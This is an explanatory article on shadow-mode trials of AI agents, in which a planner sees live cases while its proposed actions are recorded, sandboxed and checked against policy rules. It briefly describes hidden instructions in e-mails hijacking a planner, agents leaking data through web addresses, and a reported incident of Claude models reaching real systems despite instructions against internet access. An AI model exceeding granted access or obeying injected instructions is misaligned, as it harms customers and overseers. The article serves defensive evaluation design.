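# Shadow-mode evaluation of AI planners: scoring proposed actions before allowing execution

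## What a shadow run is and what question it answers

A shadow run is a trial in which an AI model receives the live inputs of a real process and proposes actions, while the people or software already in charge keep doing the job. A program records every proposed action but carries out none of them. Organisations run these trials before letting a model act on its own, to see how it would handle real cases without its mistakes affecting anyone.

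A shadow run gives the planner real inputs and records the actions it proposes without executing any of them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, describes shadow mode in nearly these terms. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on AI in small and medium-sized companies, is looser about the inputs and allows "real or realistic cases". But much of the value of live traffic lies in cases that nobody thought of, which made-up cases can't include. A trial on made-up cases, however lifelike, is therefore better counted as an offline test.

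The ban on execution applies only to actions that change something. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help keep computer services running, separates read tools, which fetch information, from write tools, which make changes. A model in shadow mode still needs its read tools, because it has to see an order to judge a complaint about it, but its write tools have no effect.

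### Agents, tools and policies

A large language model produces text. In a chat, a person reads the text and decides what to do with it. An AI agent is the same kind of model inside a program, called a harness, that turns some of the text into actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the harness as a loop that holds the prompts, tools and credentials, and manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context.

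When a customer's message arrives, the harness sends it to the model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model may respond with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the order to refund and the amount. No money moves until the harness passes the call to the payment system. The payment system returns a result, the harness sends it to the model, and the model writes its next call or stops.

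Qi and colleagues divide this loop into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. A shadow run interrupts it between planning and acting. The model perceives and plans as it would in live use, but its proposed action isn't executed, so it has no real result to reflect on.

The *planner* is the model together with its prompt and tools, and a *proposal* is the action, or plan of several actions, that the planner would have carried out. It makes sense to study the model, prompt and tools together because a reworded prompt or a new tool can change the proposals as much as a new model can. A record made with one combination therefore may not hold for another.

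In a shadow run, "policy" means what the organisation has decided that its people and programs may do. In reinforcement learning, the training of models by reward, the word means any rule that determines a system's actions from its observations. The *policy expectations* put the organisation's policy in writing, in two parts. Hard rules are conditions that code can check and that no proposal may break, for example that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid. The reference choice is the preferred action under that policy in a given case, such as refunding only the delivery fee when a parcel came late. A proposal can obey every hard rule and still differ from the reference choice.

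### An invented example

Suppose the support staff at an online shop handle refunds, address changes and account closures. The shop and its figures are invented. The company connects a planner to the staff's inbox and lets it propose the same kinds of action. For four weeks, the staff work as usual without seeing the planner's proposals, and the planner makes 2,000 of them on the same cases.

The shop can write off a mistaken refund, but a mistaken address change sends the next parcel to a stranger, and a mistaken account closure may permanently erase an order history. The company will therefore want to decide separately whether to allow each of these three kinds of action. An *action class* is a group of actions with similar permissions and consequences, for which the company grants or refuses execution together. A class can be narrower than all refunds, and small refunds are an obvious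 candidate for their own class.

Koch and Wellbrock sketch a very similar agent. It reads incoming e-mails, looks up the customer's history and order status, checks the policy rules, drafts a reply and proposes next steps. It must hand over complaints, legal threats and requests about personal data to a person. In its first stage of production, it may open an internal ticket but may not write to a customer without approval. A strict shadow run would not allow even the ticket, because someone would receive it and act on it.

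### What it is not

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of prepared tasks, so models can be compared and anyone can repeat the test. In OpenRCA, one of the benchmarks that *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* reviews, the model has to find the causes of 335 computer system failures, using the measurements recorded around them. A benchmark cannot show what a particular shop receives in its own inbox. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), another survey of the field, sensibly warns that using a trade's vocabulary does not make a benchmark realistic.

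Replaying old tickets comes closer, because the inputs were real. But a closed ticket contains notes that staff added later, and unless somebody removes them, the planner can read how the case ended before it proposes anything. A shadow run avoids this as long as the planner commits to a proposal before the employee acts.

In a simulation, the planner's actions change only a simulator or a digital copy of the system. Some set-ups, as Qi and colleagues report, use a second language model to play the part of the tools. An agent can freely delete records or transfer money, and the simulated account balance falls or the simulated customer writes back, but only the consequences that the builders put in can occur. A shadow run involves real customers, but the planner's proposed actions are not carried out, so they have no consequences. Simulation is also better for testing rare events, because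 a tester can stage a hundred attempted frauds in an afternoon, while a shadow run includes only those that happen to occur during the four weeks.

People most easily confuse a shadow run with an approval step, in which an employee sees the proposal and may let it take effect, and so no longer decides independently. Koch and Wellbrock point out that when staff very rarely override an agent, the agent may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking, and the override rate alone does not show which. In a shadow run, staff decide without seeing the proposal, so their decisions can be compared with the planner's. Showing them the planner's suggestion spoils the comparison, even if they cannot execute it.

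A canary release lets the new system act on a small share of real traffic, with a quick way to return to the old system. Qi and colleagues list shadow mode and canary release as successive stages of testing, but their release conditions put both in one tier that requires a fast rollback. A shadow run has nothing to roll back, because it only logs a wrong refund. A canary release can send that refund to a customer's bank account, and the shop then has to ask for it back.

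### Where the practice comes from

The idea is much older than AI agents. Organisations that replaced one computer system with another often ran both for a while on the same data, compared the outputs and retired the old system once the new one had proved reliable. This practice, called parallel running, meant double work, especially where clerks had to enter every record twice. The outputs were simple to compare. In a payroll, for example, each employee has one correct figure, so any difference between the systems meant that at least one of them was wrong. Two support workers, however, can treat the same complaint differently and both be right, so evaluating a planner requires written policy expectations as well as the human record.

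The other half of the idea, that a system can show an action without performing it, comes from the dry run. The term seems to go back to American fire departments that practised turning out without pumping water. In software, it means a run that lists what a program would do. For instance, the file-copying program rsync has an option that shows what it would transfer without copying anything.

Air traffic control uses the term "shadow mode" in the strict sense. *Flight Information Exchange*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, describes a demonstration of software that control centres use to exchange flight data. In shadow mode, the centres process all the live information, including radar and flight plans, "without direct impact on air traffic". A live trial directly affects traffic, so the programme requires the full set of safety and security work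 for it. The demonstration was meant to check whether the software could handle real traffic in real time, and there were no actions to judge.

Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot* reproduces a 2016 post in which Tesla explained how its cars would learn to brake on radar signals alone. A bridge or an overhead sign can look like an obstacle on radar, and ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers* quotes the company as saying that needless braking could "at worst cause injury". So at first the cars would take no action. Each car's computer would compare the moments when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. Once several cars had driven safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. The cars would begin to brake, mildly, when the data showed that false alarms would be rare. The first stage of this plan is a shadow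 run, though not called one. A driver who passes safely under a bridge without braking has shown that braking was unnecessary, whereas in the support agent's case, an employee's refusal of a refund doesn't show that paying it would have been a mistake.

In medicine, the same procedure is called silent evaluation. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, describe it as the middle stage of a three-stage framework for ethics review. In the first stage, researchers develop a model on old, de-identified records. In the second, the model runs beside normal care on current patients, but its outputs neither enter the medical record nor influence decisions. In the third, its outputs inform treatment. Longo and colleagues include the silent stage because old records may not capture the true mix of cases, equipment and working habits.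 Before a model can leave this stage, researchers must examine its performance across groups of patients and test it on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. The article is expert guidance and reports no trial results of its own.

Most silent evaluations test a model that reads an image or estimates a risk. If the model reads an X-ray, for example, its output does not affect whether the patient has a fracture, and doctors usually find out eventually. A planner's proposals are harder to check because evaluators want to observe the effect of an action that nobody took.

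### The question answered and the question left open

A shadow run addresses two questions: what would the planner have done, and would we have allowed it? The record answers the first, but someone has to judge the second. Suppose a customer of the fictional shop writes that a lamp arrived broken. The planner proposes a full refund. The employee, unaware of the proposal, offers half the price, and the customer accepts. The proposal differs from what the employee did, but whether it was impermissible or just more generous than necessary depends on the policy expectations for broken goods.

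The run also reveals much about the planner's surroundings. Koch and Wellbrock expect it to expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless referrals to a person, and messages that hijack the model's instructions. They also expect it to reveal the hidden work of employees who correct the agent, but this applies only to a looser arrangement in which staff use the output, since people who never see the proposals cannot correct them.

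A shadow run doesn't show what would have happened if the proposed actions had been carried out. The customer with the lamp might have been delighted by the full refund, or might have written again to ask about the delivery fee. The payment might have failed. Over a year, customers might have noticed that the company rarely challenges reports of broken lamps. The company can't learn any of this from four weeks of proposals, however carefully it scores them. The problem is worst for plans with several steps. If the planner proposes to refund an order and then close the account, the second step assumes a refund that never happened, and Qi and colleagues stress that a small early error in such a sequence can grow into a serious one.

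*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* compared 22 systems built on language models and classed 14 as only giving advice, six as investigating without changing anything, and two as acting by themselves within set bounds. There was less evidence for systems with more authority, which the survey attributes to the fact that carrying out an action exposes the live service to the error being studied. A shadow run avoids that exposure by executing nothing, so it provides evidence about proposals but not about their effects. The survey holds that a claim must not go beyond the setting in which it was tested, a strict rule that is plainly right for a shadow run. From 2,000 scored proposals, the shop can conclude what its planner proposes and how often the shop would have approved, but not that customers would have been content with the results.

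### The order of the stages

A shadow run is one of four stages on the way to letting a planner act:

1. **Offline tests:** the planner works on prepared or past cases, away from the live service.
2. **Shadow run:** the planner works on live cases, and its proposals go into a record and no further.
3. **Approval of each action:** an employee sees every proposal, and it takes effect only if the employee agrees.
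4. **Limited execution:** the planner carries out certain action classes by itself, within fixed limits.

Between one stage and the next stands a *gate*, a set of conditions that the company fixes in advance for each action class.

Published schemes all run a planner in shadow mode before letting it act, but they differ in the details. Qi and colleagues put simulation and deliberate attacks before shadow mode and go straight from there to a canary release, without a separate approval stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends supervised actions in between, although none of the 22 systems it compares was at that stage when its makers tested it. Koch and Wellbrock also include approvals, and only they propose a timetable. Their 90-day plan allots 25 days to the prototype and its shadow run and the next 15 to production with human approval. They have not tried the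 plan in a company. Whether 25 days are enough depends on how many cases of each action class arrive in that time, and account closures are much rarer than refund requests.

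## Running the planner without letting it act

A customer of the invented shop writes that her €40 kettle arrived cracked. In a shadow run, her message goes to the support staff as usual, and a copy goes to the harness, which starts the planner at once.

*AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls this copying traffic mirroring. It ranks shadow tests above tests in a staging environment, an imitation of the live system, because some faults appear only with real data and traffic. Shadow testing takes extra computing because the model runs on every case alongside the normal process.

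The planner now looks up the order, using credentials from the company that let it read orders, customer records and the refund policy but not change them. It has to finish reading before an employee adds notes to the case.

Next, the planner calls the refund tool. The tool has the same name and takes the same details as in live use, but its code only records the call and has no connection to the payment system. GitHub uses a similar separation in its Agentic Workflows, which let language models do chores in a software project, such as sorting bug reports. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a design in which the model has no write permission, even in normal operation. The model submits a structured request, and a separate job with the right permission carries it out. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, a server adds each request to a file, and a privileged program later reads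 the file, checks the requests and executes them. A company with this design can do a shadow run by switching off the execution step.

The company must also decide what the refund tool returns. The software library in ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* returns the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied and a flag marking the call as a dry run. GitHub's server returns an identifier, which confirms only that it has recorded the request. Such replies are truthful, but they can change what the planner does next. It may retry the refund or tell the customer that her money is on hold. A reply that the refund went through would keep the planner's behaviour closer to live use, but it would be false. The harness can also return nothing and end the case.

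### After the first suppressed action

From this point on, the real case and the planner's version of it diverge. If the tool reports a successful refund and the planner then checks the order, the live database still shows €40 paid and nothing returned. The planner may then propose a second refund. In the record this looks like a serious error, but the set-up caused it. Meanwhile, the employee has asked the customer for a photograph and she has sent one, but the planner's version of the case doesn't include the employee's request.

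An early discrepancy can make a planner more likely to fail. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had seven models do the same tasks twice with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. In one of the two runs, a program replaced a detail in the model's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as a different city. The share of wrong final results rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs. In 286 pairs the model succeeded without the change and failed with it, and in 157 of those it never repeated the call with the right value. Suppressing a refund is a different kind of disturbance from altering a tool call, and the models tested, including GPT-4o mini, are old, so the percentages don't carry over. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a planner to notice a discrepancy and correct for it.

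In GitHub's software, a request can specify an earlier request that it depends on. If the earlier request was only a preview, the software does not count it as a success, and the later request fails. This is safe, but it means a trial may reveal little about the later steps.

There are four common ways to design a run around this difficulty.

| Design | What happens after the planner proposes the refund | What the record measures |
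|---|---|---|
| Next action only | The harness stops the planner and may start it again at a later point in the real case | Single choices, each from a real state |
| Whole plan | Nothing, because the planner has already listed all its later steps | Whether the complete sequence would be permissible |
| Stubbed results | A stub reports that the refund went through | Behaviour over several steps in a partly imaginary case |
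| Disposable copy | A copy of the shop's systems carries out the refund | Behaviour over several steps, and the effects inside the copy |

### Scoring only the next action

In the kettle case, the planner proposes a full refund of €40, and the harness records the proposal and stops. An hour later, when the customer's photograph has arrived, the harness can give the planner the history up to that moment and request another proposal. If the planner proposes €40 again, each proposal responds to a different situation, so a program that added them would wrongly report €80 in refunds for a €40 kettle.

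Everything the planner sees in this design is real, but the later history contains a request for a photograph that the planner never made. The record therefore shows how the planner behaves in situations that careful employees have prepared for it, not in those it would create itself. The same problem arises on a larger scale in *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), which compares agents by the probability each assigns to the recorded next action in a shared set of histories, without running the agents. The paper lists the mismatch between those histories and the agents' own as one of the method's two drawbacks.

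The score also depends on which actions count as correct. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on recorded examples to operate websites and phone apps. At many steps several actions would have helped, but a model got credit only for the one the demonstrator had chosen. As a result, single-step scores were a weak guide to whether a model would complete a task when its actions were carried out.

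*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports a starker result from robotics, in a comparison of six versions of robot-control software on three kinds of task. How closely their movements matched recorded ones had an average correlation of only 0.308 with real success, where 1 would be a perfect match. Success in a simulation that resembled the real scene had a correlation of 0.924. Six versions is a small sample, and a robot arm can go wrong in ways that a refund can't. Both this result and the earlier one also concern imitation of one recorded action. A shop that checks proposals against written policy avoids penalising a planner for choosing differently from the employee, but it still learns nothing about what would happen next.

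### Scoring the whole plan

The company can instead ask the planner for every step in advance. For the kettle, the plan might be to refund €40 to the card, e-mail the customer the refund's reference number, and close the ticket. The validator can then find faults that no single step contains, such as two partial refunds that together exceed the price. The simulation function in ai-tool-guard checks an ordered list of calls one after another, so rules that depend on earlier calls work properly. But it runs only the policy rules, without the approval steps, rate limits or detectors for hidden instructions, so a plan that passes could still fail in live use.

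The e-mail in this plan needs a reference number that doesn't exist yet. GitHub fills such gaps with a temporary identifier, which later steps can use to refer to something an earlier step will create. But a placeholder doesn't help when a step has an unexpected result. If the customer's card has expired, for example, the payment system will refuse the refund, and the plan will have no next step unless the planner included one for that case.

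Scoring a complete plan may also fail to test the planner as it will run in live use. Most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Asking such an agent for a complete plan gives it a harder and less familiar task, so it may plan poorly even if it would have coped well step by step. Whole-plan scoring therefore suits planners that will also commit to a plan in live use, and short routines in which later steps depend little on earlier results.

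### Continuing with stubbed results

A stub lets the planner continue without issuing a real refund. It returns a success message with an invented reference number, and the planner writes its e-mail and closes the ticket. Reviewers can then read that e-mail, which they would never see if they scored only the next action. But the refund stub isn't enough on its own, because when the planner looks at the order again, the result must include the simulated refund along with live data for the rest of the order.

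Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, built stand-ins for 281 tools from the business-phone company Dialpad. They ruled out the live tools because of rate limits, the danger of changing real customer data and the frequent lack of a separate test system. They also considered fixed replies from the stand-ins insufficient, since the right reply often depends on the customer's situation and on what has already happened. So a language model writes each reply to fit the scenario, while the software keeps a history, checks the inputs and can simulate failures.

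*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones from the office software Lark, and found that simulations based on documentation alone gave generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. Stubs modelled on observed behaviour do better. *Gecko* (2026) measured how simulated tools affected a language model that judged whether an agent had completed its task. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with either. The loss is modest, but it was measured on only one benchmark with one simulator.

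In the kettle case, the stub returns success because refunds usually succeed. The real card has expired, but the run never reaches the branch where the planner must explain this to the customer. The shop can program the stub to reject some refunds, but then the shop chooses how often rejections occur and how they are worded.

The Brazilian digital bank Nubank has used stubs on a large scale for the agents that deal with its customers' cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank simulates both the tools and the customers. Tools that hold or change state get invented replies, which must have the correct format and agree with earlier replies in the conversation. Tools that only read, such as a search of the help pages, may stay live. Because the customers are simulated, this is an offline test, but a shadow run can divide its tools in the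 same way. Most of the engineering work went into integration, and the team had to keep the formats, examples and logins in line with the real tools.

The simulation ends where the tool call leaves the agent, so it doesn't test the bank's systems behind the tools. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out delays, side effects, and changes that last beyond the conversation. A planner could pass every simulated case and still order the same card twice because the real system took ten seconds to confirm the first order.

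The study compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that the bank had already deployed. The same versions ranked best and worst in simulation and in real use, but the middle two swapped places. The scores had a correlation of 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high, but four versions are too few to support a firm conclusion. The simulated customers also wrote far too much, with a median of 111 words per conversation against 19 for real customers. A shadow run avoids this distortion because it begins with messages from real people.

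When the bank later tested a new agent on live customers, the share of sessions that ended without a request for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the previous agent. The team had used simulation to help choose the new version, so the result suggests that imperfect stubs can be good enough for selecting candidates. The test compared two agents with different abilities rather than two development methods, so it doesn't show how much the simulation contributed.

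### Acting on a disposable copy

The fourth design lets the planner make real changes, but only in a branch of the original files. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026) describes a branched workspace that stores only what the agent changes and shares the rest of its data with the original. At the end, a program either merges the branch into the original or discards it, and in a shadow run it always discards it.

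This method, called copy-on-write, makes the design practical. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that duplicating a whole database for every attempt would be impractical, and that AI agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did. A shop with four weeks of cases would need a new branch for each case.

When the planner refunds the kettle in a copy of the shop's system, the copied order shows the refund. If the planner then tries to refund it again, the shop's software can refuse because nothing is left to refund. The run also tests the write operation, including permissions and error messages, which a stub cannot do.

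When a planner runs in a copy of its environment, the files, memory and database have to branch together. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a program that has stored a description of the database in its memory. If only the database branches, the program continues with an outdated description, and if only the program branches, its changes leak into the shared database. Branching everything together is often impossible when a service belongs to someone else. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's surroundings, can isolate remote data only if the remote service supports separate branches. *DeltaBox* (2026), a similar system, does not undo changes outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent runs. For remote changes, it suggests cooperation from the service, delayed sending, or a later action that compensates for the first.

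A compensating action doesn't help in a shadow run, because the customer has already seen the refund arrive. The shop must instead connect its copy of the system to a test account at its payment provider, but that account doesn't show that this customer's card has expired. E-mails go to a dummy mailbox, so nobody replies. The copy also goes out of date. It never receives the photograph that the customer sent to the employee unless the shop feeds in later events, and the shop then has to decide which of those events would still have happened after a refund.

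### GitHub's staged mode and shadow evaluation

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* separates judging a model's proposals from testing whether its writes work. It sets out four stages, in order: reports only, staged mode, shadow evaluation where necessary, and direct changes to the live project. In staged mode, the software shows what the model would do. In shadow evaluation, the model writes to a safe target outside production so that the team can see whether the writes work.

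GitHub uses "shadow" narrowly. Its staged mode, when applied to live events, is a shadow run in the wider sense, while what it calls shadow evaluation uses a disposable copy. Readers who apply advice from one company's manual to another company's tools should check which of the two the word refers to.

The guidance recommends staged mode when the main risk is a bad decision, and shadow evaluation when the team has to test permissions, simultaneous changes or the removal of duplicates. This division suits the shop. For most refunds, the hard part is deciding whether to pay and how much, and the shop can judge that from the planner's first proposal, which is based on the real state of the case. The shop can use stubs to continue longer cases, as long as it scores the later steps separately. It can use a disposable copy to test whether its refund software rejects a double payment.

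### Making action impossible

Instructing the planner not to carry out any action is an unreliable safeguard if the live tools stay connected, because the model may misread the instruction or follow a contrary one hidden in an e-mail. A software flag is better, but every piece of code that can act has to check it. In GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the built-in operations skip the write when the flag is on, but if a team adds its own operation, such as a message to a chat channel, that operation's code must check the flag itself. If the programmer forgets to include the check, the message is sent. A setting for one type of operation also overrides the general one, so a team can turn on staged mode for everything and still have one type live.

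The planner's environment should therefore prevent it from acting. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, without any passwords or access keys. A separate gateway holds the keys for the tools, another program holds the key for the language model, and a firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. Write requests wait in a buffer until the agent has finished, then pass through filters that limit their kind and number and remove secrets. For a shadow run, the gateway shouldn't have a key that can write either, so that a fault in the interception code causes an error rather than a payment.

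Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, even though their instructions ruled out internet access. The shop should test its barriers before the first live case. Someone can log in with the planner's credentials, try to refund a dummy order and contact an outside address, and confirm that both attempts fail.

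### Reads that change something

Even read access can cause problems. Opening a message may mark it as read, and an employee who sorts by unread messages will then miss it. Some help desks show colleagues who is viewing a ticket, so the staff would notice the planner. A credit check can leave a trace on the customer's file, and an outside service may charge for each lookup. Even a plain query uses capacity. Rate limits made live tools unsuitable for Laskar and colleagues, and in a shadow run the planner could use up the quota and leave an employee waiting for an order page.

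A planner can send data out even when it is only reading. If it can open any web address, it can put a customer's details in the address, and the site's owner receives them. GitHub warns that hidden instructions can lead an agent to collect secrets and upload them or hide them in public comments.

The company should check each read tool for side effects. Using a read-only copy of the database, updated every few seconds, avoids most of them. The copy lags slightly behind the original, so it may miss a change an employee has just made to the order. For tools that have no harmless version, such as the credit check, a stub is safer.

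### What to save at the moment of decision

GitHub advises teams to save a prediction when the model makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs later. By then the order has changed, the prompt may have a new version, and nobody can be sure what input the planner had. Each proposal gets its own decision record with the following fields.

| Field | What to save |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and attachments, with the time of arrival |
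| State seen | The result of every read, with its time, and whether it came from the live system, a stub or a copy |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, its settings, the instructions and the descriptions of the tools |
| Policy version | The policy expectations and the validator code in force at the time |
| Raw proposal | The tool call or plan exactly as the model wrote it |
| Verdict | Whether the validator passed or rejected the proposal |
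| Reason | The rule or condition that the proposal failed, which later helps to improve the planner or the rules |
| Tokens | The number of text units that the model read and wrote, for which providers charge |
| Delay | The time from the arrival of the message to the finished proposal |

The raw proposal needs particular care because harnesses often correct a call before using it, for example by changing the format of a date. Gurram logged both what the model wrote and what the program executed, and could therefore distinguish the model's errors from those the experiment introduced. In the same study, Gurram re-scored 33,583 old runs with a stricter method, but 12,673 of them contained only the final answer and the number of steps, which was enough to check the answer but not the tool calls. Among runs that allowed both checks, 49.4% had an acceptable answer, but only 41.5% passed the full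 check.

A record this complete is also a new collection of private data. It contains names, home addresses, complaints and sometimes photographs, and more people will read it than would normally handle the case. The shop can replace names and addresses with codes before reviewers see a record, as long as each customer always gets the same code and the amounts and dates remain. It can keep the originals in separate storage that few people can open, and delete them on a fixed date. If the model runs at an outside provider, every call sends data outside the company, even though the planner never acts. When a customer asks the shop to erase her data, the staff must also erase the copies from the shadow run.

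## Writing policy expectations that a plan can be checked against

A program can only record a verdict on a proposal if somebody has turned the organisation's policy into rules that code can apply. Suppose the invented shop's handbook tells staff to refund an item that arrived broken if the customer reports it within 30 days, to send the refund to the card she used, to ask for a photograph when they have doubts, and to be generous to regular customers. An employee can follow this easily. A program can check the date, the card and the amount, but it can't tell whether a doubt was reasonable.

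The company therefore has to divide the paragraph. The date, the card and the amount become hard rules, which the validator checks on every proposal. The advice on photographs and generosity informs the reference choice. The feasible set contains every proposal that breaks no hard rule. For a cracked €40 kettle, a €40 refund and a request for a photograph can both be in the feasible set, even though the shop prefers one of them.

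A planner shouldn't be left to check its own plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model can suggest good plans but can't guarantee them, so a separate, reliable checker has to. In one of their tests, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle than at finding them, and when it criticised its own answers it discarded some correct ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the argument for a separate checker depends on the rules in the checker, not on how well a model plans.

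### Five levels of difficulty

Some hard rules need only the proposal itself, while others need the shop's database or the history of the case.

| Level | Invented rule for the shop | What the validator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known action | The planner may propose a refund, an address change, an account closure or a reply | The list of tools |
| Allowed values | The amount is a positive sum in euros, and the reason comes from a fixed list | The schema |
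| Allowed combinations | A refund for a parcel that never arrived can't require the customer to send it back | A rule that links two fields |
| Current state | The order belongs to this customer, and the refund is no more than she has paid and not yet got back | The order record at that moment |
| Order and rate | An identity check comes before an address change, and a customer gets at most three refunds in 30 days | The history of the case and the customer |

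A schema formally describes the fields in a tool call and the values each may take. Some model providers can force the model's output to fit a schema. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to one such feature, says the model won't omit a required field or invent a value outside the allowed list. This should prevent unknown actions and forbidden values.

Rules about which values can appear together need a schema that connects fields. The JSON Schema standard can, for example, require a billing address whenever there is a credit card number, and it has an if-then-else form for more complicated conditions. But many schemas only list the allowed values for each field, so they accept every combination of those values.

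A rule about the current state can give different verdicts on the same proposal at different times. The €40 refund is permissible at noon but not at one o'clock if an employee has paid it in between. The validator must look up such facts itself. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that treats every tool call as untrusted and takes its evidence from the database and its own log of earlier events. It would ignore a note in a tool result saying that the customer has agreed to a charge. In a shadow run, the validator must also use the state at the time of the proposal, or it will reject the planner's refund because of a payment that an employee made afterwards.

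When a plan has several steps, each step changes the state that the next one needs. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) handles this by applying a rule to the state that a proposal would produce. In one example, a car's voice assistant that turns on the air conditioning must also close every window that is more than 20% open. The software turns this rule into a trigger (turning on the air conditioning), a reading to fetch (the window positions), a condition (more than 20% open) and a required action (closing those windows). If the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10% open and the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the software finds that the assistant still has to close the first two. A proposal to turn on the air conditioning and open all the windows to 50% also fails, whatever their current positions.

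The shop's validator needs the same method to check a plan with two €25 refunds on the €40 kettle. It must check the second refund against the remaining €15, even though the real order still shows €40.

Rules on order and rate depend on what the monitor records. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tested a rule for an agent that repairs computer systems. Before a destructive repair, the agent needed an approval within the last six recorded steps and a saved copy of the system within the last three. If the monitor leaves harmless diagnostic steps out of the record, an old approval looks more recent than it is. The record also has to identify the incident. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report on another.

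Ferrando also separates attempted actions from completed ones, because a blocked attempt should be recorded but has no effect. No proposed action completes in a shadow run, so the shop must decide what the limit of three refunds in 30 days applies to. If the validator counts only refunds that employees paid, the planner could propose ten refunds for one customer in a week and pass every time. It is better to count the planner's earlier permissible proposals as if the shop had paid them, with one refund per case, and to keep that tally separate from the real payments.

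Sankar and colleagues counted how often each kind of rule stopped a tool call. They wrote 45 rules, 17 of them for an online shop, and tested five small Qwen models in simulated conversations with customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. The checker stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 551 were invalid, nearly all because the agent tried to use a tool that belonged to the customer's own phone. Another 572 lacked authority, usually because the customer had not agreed or did not own the order. A further 411 came in the wrong order, 313 broke a prohibition and 157 didn't fit the current state. Some calls fell into more than one group. A schema alone would have missed most of the stopped calls. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the counts are a better guide to which rules a shop needs than to how often a current planner would break them.

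### When prose becomes code

Language models can draft the rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's instructions into rules in Cedar, a language for access rules, and an ordinary program then enforces them. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) does the same with Rego, another such language, and warns that repeated runs on the same text can produce different rules.

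Drafts like these need checking. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into candidate rules. Structural faults appeared in 37% of the airline's 79 candidates and 13% of the shop's 53. One policy sentence told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Another candidate required the customer's consent before the agent could look up a flight.

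Yu and colleagues caught these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools. That comparison does not catch a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the draft rule blocked the request while a bill was overdue. They found this error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations that had ended well, and it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The shop can test its hard rules on last year's refunds in the same way before the first live case. If a rule rejects nearly all of them, it is probably wrong, although the staff may also have gradually stopped following the handbook.

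Rules can also go wrong when information is missing. The shop can write "block the refund if the item has already been refunded" or "allow the refund only if the record shows no earlier one". Both rules give the same result unless the record fails to load. Then the first allows the refund and the second blocks it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for consent and authorisation. It is safer, but a failed lookup isn't the planner's mistake, so a shadow run should record the verdict as undecided. In the test by Sankar and colleagues, faults in the connecting software caused 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls.

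A sentence in the handbook can also be overlooked altogether. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that enforcement can't recover a condition omitted from the rules, and recommends checking that each requirement in the prose has at least one rule. The shop can number the handbook's sentences and note beside each whether it became a hard rule, part of the reference choice or a matter for human judgement.

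This doesn't prove that a rule means the same as the policy sentence it is based on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that nobody can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous. Different readings of a policy can change a score considerably. Yu and colleagues put the airline's policy in an agent's prompt without enforcing it. If the customer must confirm each change separately, 66.3% of the calls that would change something broke the policy. If one confirmation can cover several changes, 36.8% of the same calls broke it.

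Some policy sentences never become hard rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) notes that code can enforce a rule only if the necessary information is available before the action, which excludes any rule about how the customer will react. Bouchekir and colleagues met a different obstacle with ambiguous requests. Their assistant succeeded in 90% of attempts at tasks that tested whether it invented abilities or facts, but in only 50% of attempts at tasks with ambiguous requests, with ten tasks of each kind. Code can confirm that the assistant asked a question and got a yes, but not whether it should have asked. The shop has the same difficulty with photographs of broken kettles.

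### What is permitted and what the shop would choose

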